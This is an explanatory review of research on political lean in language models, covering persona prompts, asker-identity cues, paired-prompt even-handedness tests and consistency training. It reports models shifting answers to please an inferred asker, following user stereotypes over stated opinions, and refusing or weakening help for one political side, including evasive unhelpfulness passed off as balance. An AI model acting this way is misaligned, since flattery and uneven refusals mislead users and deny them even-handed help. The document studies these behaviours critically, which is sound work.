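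On the economic axis, models given the right-wing persona ended at 11.5 on average after moving at most 52.0 points, so they must have started no higher than 63.5. With the left-wing persona they ended at 92.2 after moving at most 37.8 points, so they must have started no lower than 54.4. For any starting point in that range, the right-wing persona covered 79% to 82% of the distance to its end of the scale, and the left-wing persona covered 78% to 83%. The personas were about equally effective, and the large difference in displacement came from the starting position and from movement on the other axis. The ranking reverses when the personas are compared by proximity because the models started nearer the left end, and the left-wing persona brought them closer to its end than the right-wing persona did.

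The argument is much weaker on the society axis, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further and also left them closer to its target. By the same reasoning, and given that every model started above 50, the average start was between 50 and 66. So the authoritarian persona covered 66% to 74% of the room it had, compared with 19% to 45% for the libertarian persona.

Some of that gap may come from using the wrong axis. The personas were about liberty and authority, while the society axis runs from progress to tradition, and a radical libertarian need not be progressive about everything. The government axis is a fairer test because it measures what these personas are about. The average baseline there was about 56, only slightly on the liberty side. The authoritarian persona took the models down 49.9 points, to about 6, and the libertarian persona took them up 29.3 points, to about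 85:

share covered toward authority = 49.9 / 56 = 89%

share covered toward liberty = 29.3 / 44 = 67%

So a difference remains even after allowing for where the models start, and it looks larger still in log-odds. If we treat the scores as percentages, the authoritarian shift is 3.0 and the libertarian shift is 1.5. This is only an approximation, since a questionnaire score averaged over seven models isn't the probability of one answer. The same conversion gives 2.2 to 2.6 for the economic right and 1.9 to 2.3 for the economic left, which are close to equal.

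Bućan and colleagues treat the government axis as support for their explanation, because every persona moved the models in the intended direction. They call the result an asymmetry of magnitude, not of compliance. But a model can comply with two instructions and still follow one more fully. The baseline of 56 left slightly more room to move in the authoritarian direction, so we would expect a slightly larger authoritarian shift, but the actual shift was 1.7 times the libertarian one.

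### What could explain the remaining difference?

The authoritarian persona may be stronger than the libertarian one. All the personas followed one template, with similar lengths and the same style of address, but that doesn't make them equally extreme politically. The hardline authoritarian's description begins "Order sanctified, control as salvation", and there is no obvious way to write an equally extreme libertarian. A neutral persona as long as the strongest ones moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by only 3.9 points, against an average of 37.8 for the four extreme personas, so length itself is not the cause. Each persona also had only one wording.

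The libertarian persona may have been less definite than the authoritarian one. For each pair of models, Bućan and colleagues correlated the two models' changes in answers across the 70 items. The average correlation was 0.79 for the authoritarian persona and 0.66 for the libertarian one, the lowest of the four personas. A description that left more items open could explain why the models agreed less about what a radical libertarian would say. This evidence is weak because smaller shifts also make correlations noisier, but it points to the persona as much as to the models.

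Another possibility is that models link economic and social views. In two follow-up tests, Bućan and colleagues used personas that combined positions on two axes, such as a left-wing traditionalist or a free-market progressive. On the map of economics and society, all seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the familiar combinations (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the unfamiliar ones. On the map of economics and government, six of the seven favoured left with liberty and right with authority, and Grok-4.3 was about even. The personas in the second test didn't mention the society axis, yet the authoritarian-right persona moved every model to the traditional side of it.

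Packages of this kind inflate the rightward displacement. When a left-progressive model plays a right-winger, its social answers can become more traditional as its economic answers move right, and displacement includes both shifts. Its social answers already roughly match the package when it plays a left-winger. This doesn't directly explain the gap on the government axis, which measures only movement along that axis.

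The questionnaire may partly create these packages, because many of its items count toward more than one axis, which makes some combinations of scores impossible however a model answers. But there is also some evidence that models package views themselves, from a test that doesn't depend on how a political quiz scores its items. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) asked models to write as people whose views were unusual for their group, such as a liberal who favours more military spending. Steerability was 9.7% lower for these personas than for those with the expected views.

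Saturation is a third possible explanation. A model saturates when a stronger prompt stops moving it further. Five of the seven models even moved back, scoring *less* left-wing on economics with the most radical left-wing persona than with the middle version. A shift to neutral answers doesn't explain this, since these models chose the neutral option for only 1.9% of answers, compared with 37.9% at baseline.

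A limit at the end of the scale would explain why the models stopped, but not why they turned back. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist extreme positions, but say the prompt or the questionnaire could also be at fault. For example, a revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft might reject mild reforms that the questionnaire counts as left-wing. The results of statistical tests of the reversal also depended on how the researchers grouped the data, so they present it as a description and not as an established effect. They report the reversal for the economic-left personas, where the asymmetry almost disappears after accounting for how much room the models had to move, so it is a poor explanation for the libertarian shortfall.

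A better test would compare the two personas only on items that a model answered neutrally at baseline, where it had equal room to move left or right. Bućan and colleagues have released all the raw answers, so anyone could run this comparison. It would work best for Qwen3.6 Max Preview, which gave neutral answers 82% of the time at baseline. It would hardly work for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did so 6% of the time.

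### Which political positions are hardest to reach?

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, a September 2026 study, found that how easily models can be steered toward authoritarian positions depends heavily on which kind of authoritarian they are asked to be. If they had a hidden pull toward the authoritarian right, they should be easy to steer toward authority in general. The study gave the Political Compass to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, using personas from all four corners of the compass and a centrist, and averaging over 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details for each condition.

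One of its measures is the share of items on which a model's most likely answer points toward the persona's side. Random answers score 50%, and so did Gemma 3 1B with every persona. The larger models followed the personas much better, and the largest in each family scored as follows:

| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Gemma 3 27B: social | Qwen3 32B: economic | Qwen3 32B: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
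| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

The authoritarian-left persona was the one that clearly failed. Across the seven models other than Gemma 3 1B, it produced left-wing economic answers 74% of the time but authoritarian social answers only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The models weren't refusing. When the researchers let them explain their answers, a search found refusal phrases in 0.04% of the explanations on social items.

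The models' explanations suggest a problem with the questionnaire. Playing an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The Compass scores both answers as libertarian, but a committed communist might well give them. These are selected examples, and the study doesn't establish how common such reasoning is, but they show how a model could play the part sensibly and get the wrong score. The Compass measures authoritarianism largely by conservative views, so it is easier for a model to score as authoritarian when playing the authoritarian right than when playing the authoritarian left.

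The table also supports the suspicion that the word "libertarian" can shift economic answers to the right. In both models, the libertarian leftist was less left-wing on economics than the authoritarian leftist, and the libertarian rightist was more right-wing than the authoritarian rightist. The word may not be the whole cause, because the study's personas include a Marxist and a laissez-faire capitalist, names that describe economic views more than views on liberty. A comparison between "left-libertarian" and "right-authoritarian" therefore doesn't isolate the difference between left and right.

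With no persona, Gemma 3 27B gave left-wing economic answers to 71% of items and libertarian social answers to 70%. On the social axis, the authoritarian-right persona covered 73% of its available room and the libertarian-left persona covered 80%, so the model's starting position explains that asymmetry well. It explains the economic asymmetry less well, because the same personas covered 68% and 45% of their room on that axis. Qwen3 32B shows the same pattern. Its authoritarian-right and libertarian-left personas covered 64% and 65% on the social axis, but 51% and 36% on the economic axis.

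This is the opposite of what Bućan and colleagues' averages show, where the economic asymmetry nearly vanished and the authority asymmetry remained. The two studies tested different models, so both results could be correct for the models tested. But a general disposition toward the authoritarian right should affect the same questions more consistently than this. The reversal fits better with differences in the personas and the items.

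The wording of a persona affects how far it moves a model. In the larger Gemma and Qwen models, descriptions of several sentences usually produced more extreme economic positions than short labels did. The extra detail had no such effect in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B, which started at −2.73 on the economic axis, reached 6.94 as a laissez-faire capitalist and −7.42 as a Marxist. It moved about twice as far right as left, but the Marxist persona brought it slightly closer to the end of the scale. The capitalist persona covered 76% of the distance from the starting point to the right end of the scale, and the Marxist persona covered 65% of the distance to the left end.

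*POW* (2025) used a different task, testing which political positions models would argue for, and found nearly the opposite pattern in the positions they could reach. Most models were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian views of the left or the right, or for views that combined free markets with social liberalism. Most would, however, argue for positions further to the liberal left than their own defaults. Exceptions included a Mistral model with a broader range and DeepSeek-R1, which covered only 1% of the political map and stayed near the economic centre, on the somewhat authoritarian side.

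When Bućan and colleagues told DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 that it could refuse any questionnaire item, it refused only 5 of 420, and just one of those was under the authoritarian persona. This suggests that the forced choice between fixed answers doesn't fully explain why the authoritarian right looks so easy to reach on questionnaires, though the test covered only one model. Choosing "strongly agree" while playing a character is also a much smaller commitment than writing an argument for a view, and *POW* includes some much older models, such as Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 2.1. Even so, if the models had a right-wing disposition that held across contexts, right-wing arguments should also be easier to obtain, and for most of the models in *POW* they were harder.

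## Is the model adapting to the person it thinks is asking?

Language models clearly change their political answers when the asker states a political identity. Their usual left lean may also be an adaptation to an imagined asker, but this is less certain, and most of the evidence for it also fits a real left-wing preference. Törnberg and Schimmel proposed the idea in May 2026, after testing six models with a single added sentence about who was asking. Unlike a persona prompt, that sentence did not tell the model to play a part.

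### What happens when the asker names a party

The experiment produced 30,990 answers in two phases. In the first, the models had no information about the asker and answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and the 1,540 Pew survey questions. In the second, they answered both quizzes again, along with the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. This time the asker was either unidentified or presented as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, an academic studying language models, or a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation.

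For each survey question, Törnberg and Schimmel measured the Wasserstein distance from the model's answer to the spread of answers that Democrats gave, and did the same for Republicans. With no cue, the models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the survey questions. On the 500 partisan ones, the ranges across the six models were:

| Asker | Share of questions answered more like Democrats |
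|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Academic | Within 5 points of each model's no-cue figure |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue moved every model across the midline on these questions. On the Political Compass, it moved five of the six models to the right of centre. DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to 0.73 on a scale from −2 to 2, while GPT-4o stayed left of centre, going from −1.12 to −0.50. The think-tank names had smaller effects with the same asymmetry. This result is useful because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" is hard to read as an instruction to answer like a conservative.

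The conservative cue brought the models 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers on average, and the progressive cue brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats', which is where the eightfold asymmetry comes from. All six models moved further right than left. If direction made no difference, all six would move further in the same direction about 3% of the time, the lowest probability the test can give with so few models.

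### Is the rightward shift really eight times as large?

The ratio of eight is unstable because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. A statistical model that measured both shifts by distance from Democrats' answers gave a ratio of about 13. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive cue's effect on that distance was 0.000, so no ratio can be calculated. Yet the same cue raised the share of questions answered more like Democrats by 10 to 17 percentage points.

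One likely reason for the mismatch is that a model's distance from Democrats can rise when it moves to the left of the typical Democrat. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, and 40% of Democrats choose the most progressive one, 40% the next, 15% the third and 5% the last. A model that gives the second answer is 0.22 from the Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a progressive cue moves it to the most progressive answer, the distance rises to 0.28. GPT-5 may have moved left in this way on the 30 most partisan questions, where the progressive cue raised its distance from 0.172 to 0.186.

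The share of questions answered more like Democrats largely avoids this problem, because an answer further to the left is also further from Republicans. It does have a ceiling, so log-odds are the fairer scale. The published text gives ranges for the six models and no full list, but the ranges pin down the two extreme cases fairly well:

| Case | No cue | Progressive cue | Conservative cue | Shift left, log-odds | Shift right, log-odds | Ratio |
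|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints of the ranges | 73.5% | 89% | 28.5% | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.8 |
| Model that moved least to the right | 70–71% | 85–88% | 42–43% | 0.8–1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Model that moved most to the right | 76–77% | 86–93% | 14–15% | 0.7–1.4 | 2.9–3.0 | 2.1–4.5 |

These conversions are approximate because they treat a share of questions as if it were the chance of one answer. But no combination of figures within the published ranges gives a ratio above 5, and the typical model was probably about twice as easy to move right as left. The difference nearly disappears when each shift is measured as a share of the room available. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the progressive cue moved answers 58% of the way to the progressive end of the scale, and the conservative cue moved them 61% of the way to the conservative end.

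### Does a bare question suggest a left-wing asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel explain the asymmetry by what the model infers about the asker when the prompt doesn't identify one. A multiple-choice survey question looks like an academic wrote it, and people often portray academics as left-leaning. On this account, the default prompt already suggests a left-leaning asker. Saying that the asker is a progressive Democrat therefore adds little, while saying that the asker is a conservative Republican replaces that cue with the opposite one.

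If d is the leftward push hidden in the bare question, and L and R are the full pushes of the two stated identities, then on the log-odds scale:

shift left = L − d

shift right = R + d

If the two identities have equally strong effects, the midpoint figures give L = R = 1.5 and d = 0.44. Subtracting d from the baseline lowers the share of questions answered more like Democrats from 73.5% to 64%. So even if the hidden cue caused all of the asymmetry that remains in log-odds, it would explain less than half of the baseline lean.

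The most direct evidence for a hidden cue comes from asking the models about the asker. On the 30 most partisan questions, each model had to state which answer the asker wanted to hear, then give its own. With no cue about the asker's politics, the models picked the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the answer more typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic share rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, the models wrote 353 descriptions of the person most likely to be asking. Of these, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

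These reports show that the models associate a bare survey question with researchers and with Democratic answers. They don't show that this association causes the models' own answers, and Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's self-reports can differ from the computation behind its output. The influence could also run the other way, since a model that treats the left-wing answer as correct would predict that any sensible asker wants it. Each model also gave both answers in one response, so the second may match the first only for consistency.

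Another of their results fits the explanation poorly. When the models rated the default asker's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel call this slightly left of centre and count it as support for their account, but it seems closer to evidence that the models assume a neutral asker. A model might still predict that a neutral researcher would prefer the left-wing answer.

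The academic control shows that not every sentence about the asker moves the model to the right. It can't confirm that a hidden cue already leads models to assume an academic is asking, because mentioning an academic should also have no effect if models ignore askers whose politics they can't guess.

A better test is to replace the academic with somebody else. Törnberg and Schimmel used the same 30 questions but described the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a survey from the mail. Compared with no cue, these changed the average distance from Democrats' answers by 0.035, −0.008 and 0.032, respectively. The conservative Republican cue changed it by 0.469. If an imagined academic caused much of the lean, the retiree cue should have reduced it more.

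GPT-5 is a partial exception because all three ordinary askers moved it away from Democrats, by 0.06 to 0.14. The default asker may therefore matter more for that model. Two of the three sentences still mention a survey and could lead a model to infer that a pollster is asking, which weakens the test. On this evidence, the inferred asker probably explains a small part of the left lean in most of these models.

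### Why do the most left-leaning models move furthest right?

Across the six models, those with a larger baseline lean tended to shift more under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80) and less under the progressive one (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model with a firm left-wing disposition should resist a conservative cue, so they take the first correlation as evidence of accommodation. They also use it to argue against the instruction-following explanation.

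With only six models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Calculating the shift also involves subtracting the baseline, which can produce a strong correlation by itself. If starting and end positions were unrelated but varied equally across models, the lean and the shift would still correlate at 0.71. Chance errors in the baseline add to this correlation because they affect both the lean and the shift.

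The supplement gives each model's figures for the 30 most partisan questions. On these questions, the lean and the shift correlate at 0.83. Because the shift is calculated by subtracting one position from the other, the correlation would be 0.57 even if the starting and end positions were unrelated but had the same spread as the observed ones. Correlating the lean with the end position avoids the subtraction and gives 0.55, meaning that models that started closer to Democrats tended to end further from them. This correlation drops to 0.18 without GPT-5, so most of the pattern comes from that model.

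Even if the correlation is real, several mechanisms could produce it:

- **A limit on the scale.** This works only if the cue is strong enough to take every model close to the same end point. With shares that start between 70% and 77%, an equal push of 1.94 log-odds would move every model by about 45 points and produce almost no correlation.
- **Accommodation.** A model that adapts more to its asker would lean further left when it imagines a left-wing academic and go further right when it meets a conservative. One trait would cause both the lean and the shift.
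- **A weakly held preference.** A model may have a real left-wing position and give it up partly when the asker disagrees.

The last of these is easy to overlook because how extreme a position is can be confused with how firmly the model holds it. Suppose two models stand at −4 and −2 on a left-right scale, and each gives answers halfway between its own position and the asker's. A conservative at 6 moves them to 1 and 2, shifts of 5 and 4 points. A progressive at −6 moves them to −5 and −4, shifts of 1 and 2 points. The more left-wing model moves further right and less far left, as in the experiment, and both models are easier to push right than left. In this example, the models' left-wing positions are real, and the bare question carries no hidden cue about who is asking.

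With more models, the end positions could help separate these explanations. If models share an end point, where they started should make no difference. If they are accommodating the person they think is asking, the most left-leaning models should end furthest right. If they partly hold a preference, those models should stay somewhat further left than the others. The 0.55 figure points toward accommodation, but it depends too heavily on GPT-5 to settle the question.

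### Do other experiments find the same asymmetry?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but the effect of a stated identity holds up well. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them write short opinions on 450 invented news items, each containing facts that favoured both sides. In one condition, the system prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine groups from Pew's typology, such as "Committed Conservatives". A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the opinions from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

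All 13 models shifted toward the side that the label implied, but the asymmetry was much smaller than eightfold. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, the two most changeable models, moved by up to 9.0 points for right-leaning users and up to 7.0 for left-leaning ones. These are maximum values for two models, so they are weak evidence about the other eleven. Six of the 13 models moved less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the most conservative group, than for Committed Conservatives. Because a stronger identity doesn't always produce a larger shift, it is risky to assume that "progressive Democrat" and "conservative Republican" are equally strong cues.

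Fu and colleagues also tested users who stated both an identity and an opinion. The two cues together produced average shifts of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the shifts from each cue alone added up to 6.6 to 10.5. This supports one step in the inferred-asker argument, that a second cue adds little once a first has moved the model. It doesn't show that a bare question contains a first cue. The scale also stops at 10, so the combined shifts would fall short of the sum in any case.

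The November study *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found an asymmetry in the other direction. Models debated users who defended a set position, sometimes one at odds with their own politics. After statistical adjustment, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's position than a right-wing user's. They adopted even conservative positions more often from left-wing users (37.0% of the time) than from radical right users (10.8%).

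The two results can both be true. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a cue moves models that already agree with progressives, while the debate study compared users who were defending the same position, so the models' starting point matters less. If models only tried to please whoever was asking, right-wing users should have done about as well as left-wing ones. They did worse, which fits a left-wing preference better. But the users argued in ways typical of their politics, and the left-wing users may just have made arguments that worked better on these models.

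### Is this sycophancy?

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) accepts that models accommodate conservative users more than liberal ones. It describes the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is that the human raters whose judgments guide training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and models generalise from this. Critics doubt that these political tests measure sycophancy at all.

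In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models 418 statements from Germany's official voting-advice questionnaire. They added details of real parliamentary leaders, using either "I am [name]", as if the leader were asking, or "You are [name]", as an instruction to play the leader. They expected the first wording to shift the answers partly and the second to shift them completely, but the effects were hardly distinguishable. They therefore prefer to call the shift "persona-based steerability", a term that doesn't imply any intent to flatter.

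The first version of *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) includes the detailed results for ChatGPT-3.5. The table shows the model's agreement with each leader's own party and how many points each wording added.

| Leader's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | +10.3 | +6.6 |
| Greens | 63.5% | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | +4.7 | +5.1 |
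| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | +8.7 | +7.7 |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | +8.7 | +13.1 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | +11.3 | +12.7 |

The average effect is almost the same for "I am" (8.9 points) and "You are" (8.6 points). But with "I am", the three parties on the right gained 9.6 points on average and the three on the left gained 8.2, while with "You are" the gains were 11.2 and 6.1. Telling this old model to play a part therefore produced a clear asymmetry, and telling it who was asking produced very little. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the asymmetry comes mainly from adapting to the asker, although one model and six politicians are a small sample.

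Even similar shifts wouldn't prove a shared cause, since a model could reach the same answer by imitating a politician or by trying to please one. The stronger objection is to the word "sycophancy", which means behaviour meant to win approval. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They suggest the terms "response alignment" or "agreeableness bias" when researchers haven't asked users how they perceive the answers. In the comments on an early forum test, *evaluating llama 3 for political sycophancy*, Radford Neal regarded such matching as a natural tendency of language models, and doubted that it was much evidence of sycophancy unless one expected later training to remove it. *Framing the Narrative*, which also tests the effect of user biographies,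 notes that some researchers call the same adaptation steerability.

The experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is substantive. A sycophantic model should follow a stated opinion at least as readily as one it has to infer from a label. But the more a model followed labels, the less it tended to follow stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 reacted most strongly to labels and moved *against* stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Those two models seem to have responded to a stereotype of the user rather than to what the user said.

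The results for users whose opinions conflict with their identity call for some caution, because GPT-4.1 wrote the opinions and didn't always produce a real conflict. One "right-leaning" text in the voice of a left-wing user ends by calling for paid family leave as a right. The tests in which users gave an opinion but no identity avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that a model's strong response to identity cues need not come from a general tendency to agree with users.

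## Does uneven help with left and right requests show a preference?

Uneven help with left and right requests would be good evidence of a preference if the requests differed only in their politics, but they usually differ in other ways too. Most published scores also don't show which side got the better help.

Still, requests for help can provide evidence that opinion questions can't. A request for an essay on gun control usually shows which side the asker is on, so if a model keeps writing worse essays for one side, accommodation can't easily explain the difference.

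### How the paired-prompts test works

The best-known test is an automated one that Anthropic released in November 2025, during what Fortune (2025) described as a Trump administration campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test's 1,350 pairs of prompts, which cover 150 topics, mainly from US politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing perspectives, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare policy. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about what research supports a position.

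The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. A second model, the grader, then marks the pair of answers as even-handed if both are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also checks whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, for example with a caveat or counterargument, and whether the model refused.

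Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and got these results:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

The last column matters because Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably change the results. The table therefore compares the models' behavior as Anthropic configured them rather than their underlying dispositions.

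Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% to 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9% of requests. Those refusals could affect at most 18% of its pairs, if it never refused both requests in a pair. Since 34% of its pairs were uneven, at least 16% of its pairs were uneven because of differences between two answers it did give.

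Törnberg and Schimmel found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick all gave left-leaning answers by default. The three models' even-handedness scores range from 66% to 94%, so a left-leaning default evidently doesn't determine how evenly a model helps each side.

Anthropic's later models score about the same. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In late June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of each other, and that Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests. Anthropic had slightly changed the grading software by then, so small differences from earlier scores mean little. The test also appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September.

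### How much depends on the grader?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when both graded them for even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so the two models would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

The choice of grader made the most difference for Llama 4, the model with the most striking score. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs where one answer was polite but never did the task, or where one side got clearly better arguments. Claude graded both kinds of pair as failures. The two graders applied different standards of equal help, so adding more prompts wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

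### Uneven in which direction?

An even-handedness score has no direction. If a model scores 66%, the other 34% of pairs might all favour the left, or half might favour each side. The refusal rate has the same problem, since 5% overall could mean 10% for one side and none for the other. A measure of preference needs a sign:

net lean = share of pairs that favour the left − share that favour the right

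A model can apparently treat about half of all pairs unevenly without preferring either side. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Its score on Anthropic's pairs fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. If the four positions were about equally common, the articles had no overall lean, and the model just learned to write partisan prose. The score was 64.8% when each training prompt also named the article's slant and the researchers then asked for unbiased writing. Harris and colleagues treat these figures as rough, because closely related Claude models wrote the articles and graded the results.

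### Can training make a model more consistent?

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler kind of unevenness, which they call covert political bias. Their test pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism, or Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. The model is asked to say that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in five request formats, for a total of 1,000 pairs. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam, offering criticism of particular doctrines and movements instead.

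A grader scores each pair of answers for what the study calls sentiment consistency. It checks for 38 techniques, such as hedging only one side's claims or using loaded words for one side, and rates the two answers as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A separate measure, helpfulness consistency, is the average rating across answers, each marked unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. This average doesn't show whether the two sides got equal help. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that always partly helped both.

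The two scores are still useful together, because a model can look balanced by not taking a position. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, had the highest sentiment consistency of any commercial model in the study (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness (24.4%).

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a political position or figure was, and the reward depended on how helpful the answer was. The other half asked the model to "tell me about" a topic. For these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, and the reward for balance was highest for an answer midway between them. The researchers multiplied this reward (1 to 4) by a reward for helpfulness (0, 1 or 3), so a balanced and helpful answer earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a helpful but strongly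 slanted one 3.

The table shows the results, including scores on Anthropic's pairs. The last column places models on a scale derived from their choices between 136 US policy proposals, where Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. (The politicians' positions come from a language model imitating them.)

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness | Anthropic's pairs | Policy position |
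|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | Mostly refused |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | Not given |

The training moved the model's policy choices 3.1 points toward the centre, although no training prompt asked it to choose between policies. That fits the idea that a single disposition affects both how a model writes and what it chooses. But half the training rewarded answers midway between left and right, so the model may just have learned to be moderate. The result also comes from one small model, whose choices stayed well on the Democratic side.

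A model's policy position poorly predicts how unevenly it helps with left and right requests. GPT-5.5 is far to the left of Claude Opus 4.7 but has the same score on Anthropic's paired prompts. Grok 4.3, the only model right of centre, has the worst score, though the score doesn't show whether Grok favoured the right.

The trained model ranked first with all four of Phan and colleagues' graders, but the order of the other models changed with the grader. Among the six commercial models in this comparison, GPT-5.5 had the best average when GPT-5.5 was the grader, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did when DeepSeek was the grader. The form of the request mattered even more. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% for helpfulness when asked to argue that something was good or bad, and 39% when asked to "tell me" how good or bad it was. Adding Anthropic's even-handedness prompt raised Claude's sentiment consistency from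 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%.

One small check in the study compares left-wing and right-wing requests. Before choosing Gemini to write the slanted answers, Phan and colleagues asked four models to write a left-wing and a right-wing answer on each topic, and counted how often a model refused or slanted its answer the opposite way. Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 did so for 0.2% of left-wing requests and no right-wing ones. GPT-5.5 did so for 1.9% of right-wing requests and no left-wing ones, mostly on race and identity. So three of the four models complied with requests in both directions almost every time. The check didn't measure how far each answer moved from the model's normal one, so one direction could still have had a stronger effect.

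### When the two requests aren't equal

Some of Phan and colleagues' pairs don't seem equivalent. One pair is "systemic racism" and "rugged individualism", so one of the prompts asks the model to argue that systemic racism is good. No left-wing user would want that essay, and a model could refuse to write it because it sounds racist, yet still agree to praise individualism. This difference in implied harm would make the model look biased against the left, though on other topics such a difference could make it look biased against the right.

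Differences in factual support cause a similar problem. In some of Anthropic's prompts, the user asks what research supports a position. If one position has more research behind it, an honest model will give its supporters a longer and more confident answer. An even-handedness grader that checks whether the evidence in both answers is equally strong may then penalise the model for being accurate.

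A request can also rest on a premise the model doesn't believe. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) studied this using international conflicts. The countries don't map onto left and right, but the design is much better controlled than in the political tests. Each scenario describes a crime under international law and has two versions, identical except that the countries are swapped. In one version of a scenario, the Russian armed forces bomb an apartment building in the invented town of Eastville in 2028, killing 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the other, Ukraine bombs the building, killing 106 Russian civilians. The model has to classify the crime, rate its severity, or argue for the attacker or the victim.

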